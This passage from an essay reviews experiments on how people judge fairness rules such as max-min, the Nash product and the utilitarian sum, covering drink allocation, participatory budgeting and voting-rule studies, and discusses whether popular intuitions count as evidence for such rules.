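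Gates and colleagues also ran a veil version of their drink problem, in which the participant was one of the two guests but didn't know which. This moved people away from max-min. Their choices were 8.7 standard errors above random on the total and 7.8 on the minimum, and a model fitted to everyone's choices put about equal weight on both. In the versions where participants had no drink at stake, the same model put all the weight on the minimum.

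That shift is some evidence against Harsanyi's view that max-min is only extreme caution. If people protected the worse-off guest because they were afraid of being that guest, they should have protected him more when they could end up in his place. Instead they protected him less, perhaps because most people will happily risk a disappointing drink themselves but hesitate to impose that risk on someone else. The comparison involves only about 35 people in each version, so it needs repeating, preferably with a choice that matters more to people than drinks.

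### Budgets and people who vote on them

Real voters have something to gain, so their views of fairness are harder to infer. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. Andreoni and Miller classified them as weakly selfish, weakly utilitarian or weakly Rawlsian. Even the weakly Rawlsian people put 65% of the weight on their own payoff.

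Their formula translates into the inequality aversion α from earlier, where 0 is the utilitarian rule, 1 is the Nash product and infinity is max-min. The weakly utilitarian type has an α of about 0.33 and the weakly Rawlsian type about 1.35. In the town without the school, a council using 1.35 would give the park 54%, the library 32% and the clinic 14%. So the most "Rawlsian" preferences in this experiment were much closer to the Nash product than to max-min.

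Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked 100 students in Israel and Poland to play the manager of a shopping mall who has 10 million shekels to spend on projects that benefit five stores. In one problem, funding projects 1, 3 and 5 would raise every store's revenue by between 10 and 12 million, for a total of 54 million. Funding projects 1, 2, 4 and 5 would bring the total to 57 million but raise one store's revenue by only 7 million.

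The researchers offered five sets of projects in each problem and attributed each set to a different rule:

| Rule | Israeli students | Polish students |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 37% | 41% |
| Sum | 31% | 29% |
| Max-min | 21% | 17% |
| Two proportional methods, combined | 12% | 12% |

The problems printed with the study cast doubt on these figures. Rosenfeld and Talmon say they selected problems in which all five rules choose different sets. But in all five printed problems, the same affordable set has both the highest total and the highest product, and in one, the set with the highest minimum isn't among the options. It is therefore unclear how a vote for the Nash product differs from a vote for the sum, and the support for max-min is also uncertain.

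When the same students ranked written descriptions of the aims, they put the mall's total revenue clearly first, with an average rank of about 1.5. Not neglecting any store had an average rank of 2.3 to 2.5. The description meant to represent the Nash product was about equalising the stores' gains, which is a different aim, so this ranking doesn't test the Nash product.

Later work compares the method of equal shares, which lets voters pool equal parts of the budget, with the greedy rule that most cities use. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, had 180 students in Zurich vote on 24 fictional projects and then rate two outcomes without knowing which rule had produced which. On a scale from 1 to 5, equal shares scored 3.61 for fairness and the greedy rule scored 2.99, and 87% of participants rated equal shares as fairer. After participants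 received an explanation of the results, the score for equal shares rose to 3.93.

Of the students who saw how the two rules work, 49% said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule, but the students still trusted equal shares more. This suggests that a fair-looking result can matter more to voters than a simple rule.

Voters rated the greedy outcome as fairer when it funded more of the projects they had chosen, but Yang and colleagues found no significant link of this kind for equal shares. Fairness ratings from people with a stake in the outcome can therefore partly reflect how well they did. The comparison didn't include max-min. It shows that voters prefer a more proportional result to a majoritarian one, but they might object just as strongly to giving a project with one supporter as much money as a project with sixty.

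### Does popular judgement count as evidence?

Philosophers rely on intuitions about cases. Harsanyi's antibiotic example works only if readers agree that the healthier patient should get the drug, and Rawls tested his principles against "considered judgements". As Moore and colleagues point out, writers usually check a rule against their own reactions to a few examples they picked. Asking hundreds of people about randomly generated cases is a better test. A council also has a practical reason to care what residents think, because they have to live with the rule and may stop voting if they find it unfair.

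However, a majority's approval is a strange test for a rule meant to protect minorities. If the 60 park supporters think it fair to spend everything on the park, their approval doesn't address the complaint of the 10 people who wanted a clinic. Counting 116 answers against 37 also means judging fairness by adding up people, an approach that critics of utilitarianism dispute.

People's answers aren't stable either. In Rosenfeld and Talmon's study, only about a fifth of the participants ranked the aims in roughly the order their own choices implied. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* cites research from 2020 in which people favoured different principles depending on whether the question was abstract or gave concrete examples. According to *Biases in choices about fairness*, choices about inequality may also share the biases that psychologists know from choices about risk. If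 so, describing a budget as a set of gains or cuts could change what people call fair.

These objections limit how the evidence can be used, but it is still helpful, mainly as a check on axioms that sound harmless. For instance, many of Charness and Rabin's participants limited how much the better-off person should lose, while Hammond equity sets no such limit. The fruit experiment is an equally good check in the other direction, because most people accepted a large loss in the total when the worst-off person needed something for her health.

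The experiments with outsiders barely test the main objection to max-min for a town budget, which is that it ignores group size. Moore and colleagues gave every group 33 people, Gates and colleagues had two guests, and Rosenfeld and Talmon counted each store once. Moore and colleagues suggest varying group sizes in future work. Until someone does, nobody knows how many of the people who favoured an even split among three equal groups would still favour it if the groups had 60, 30 and 10 members.
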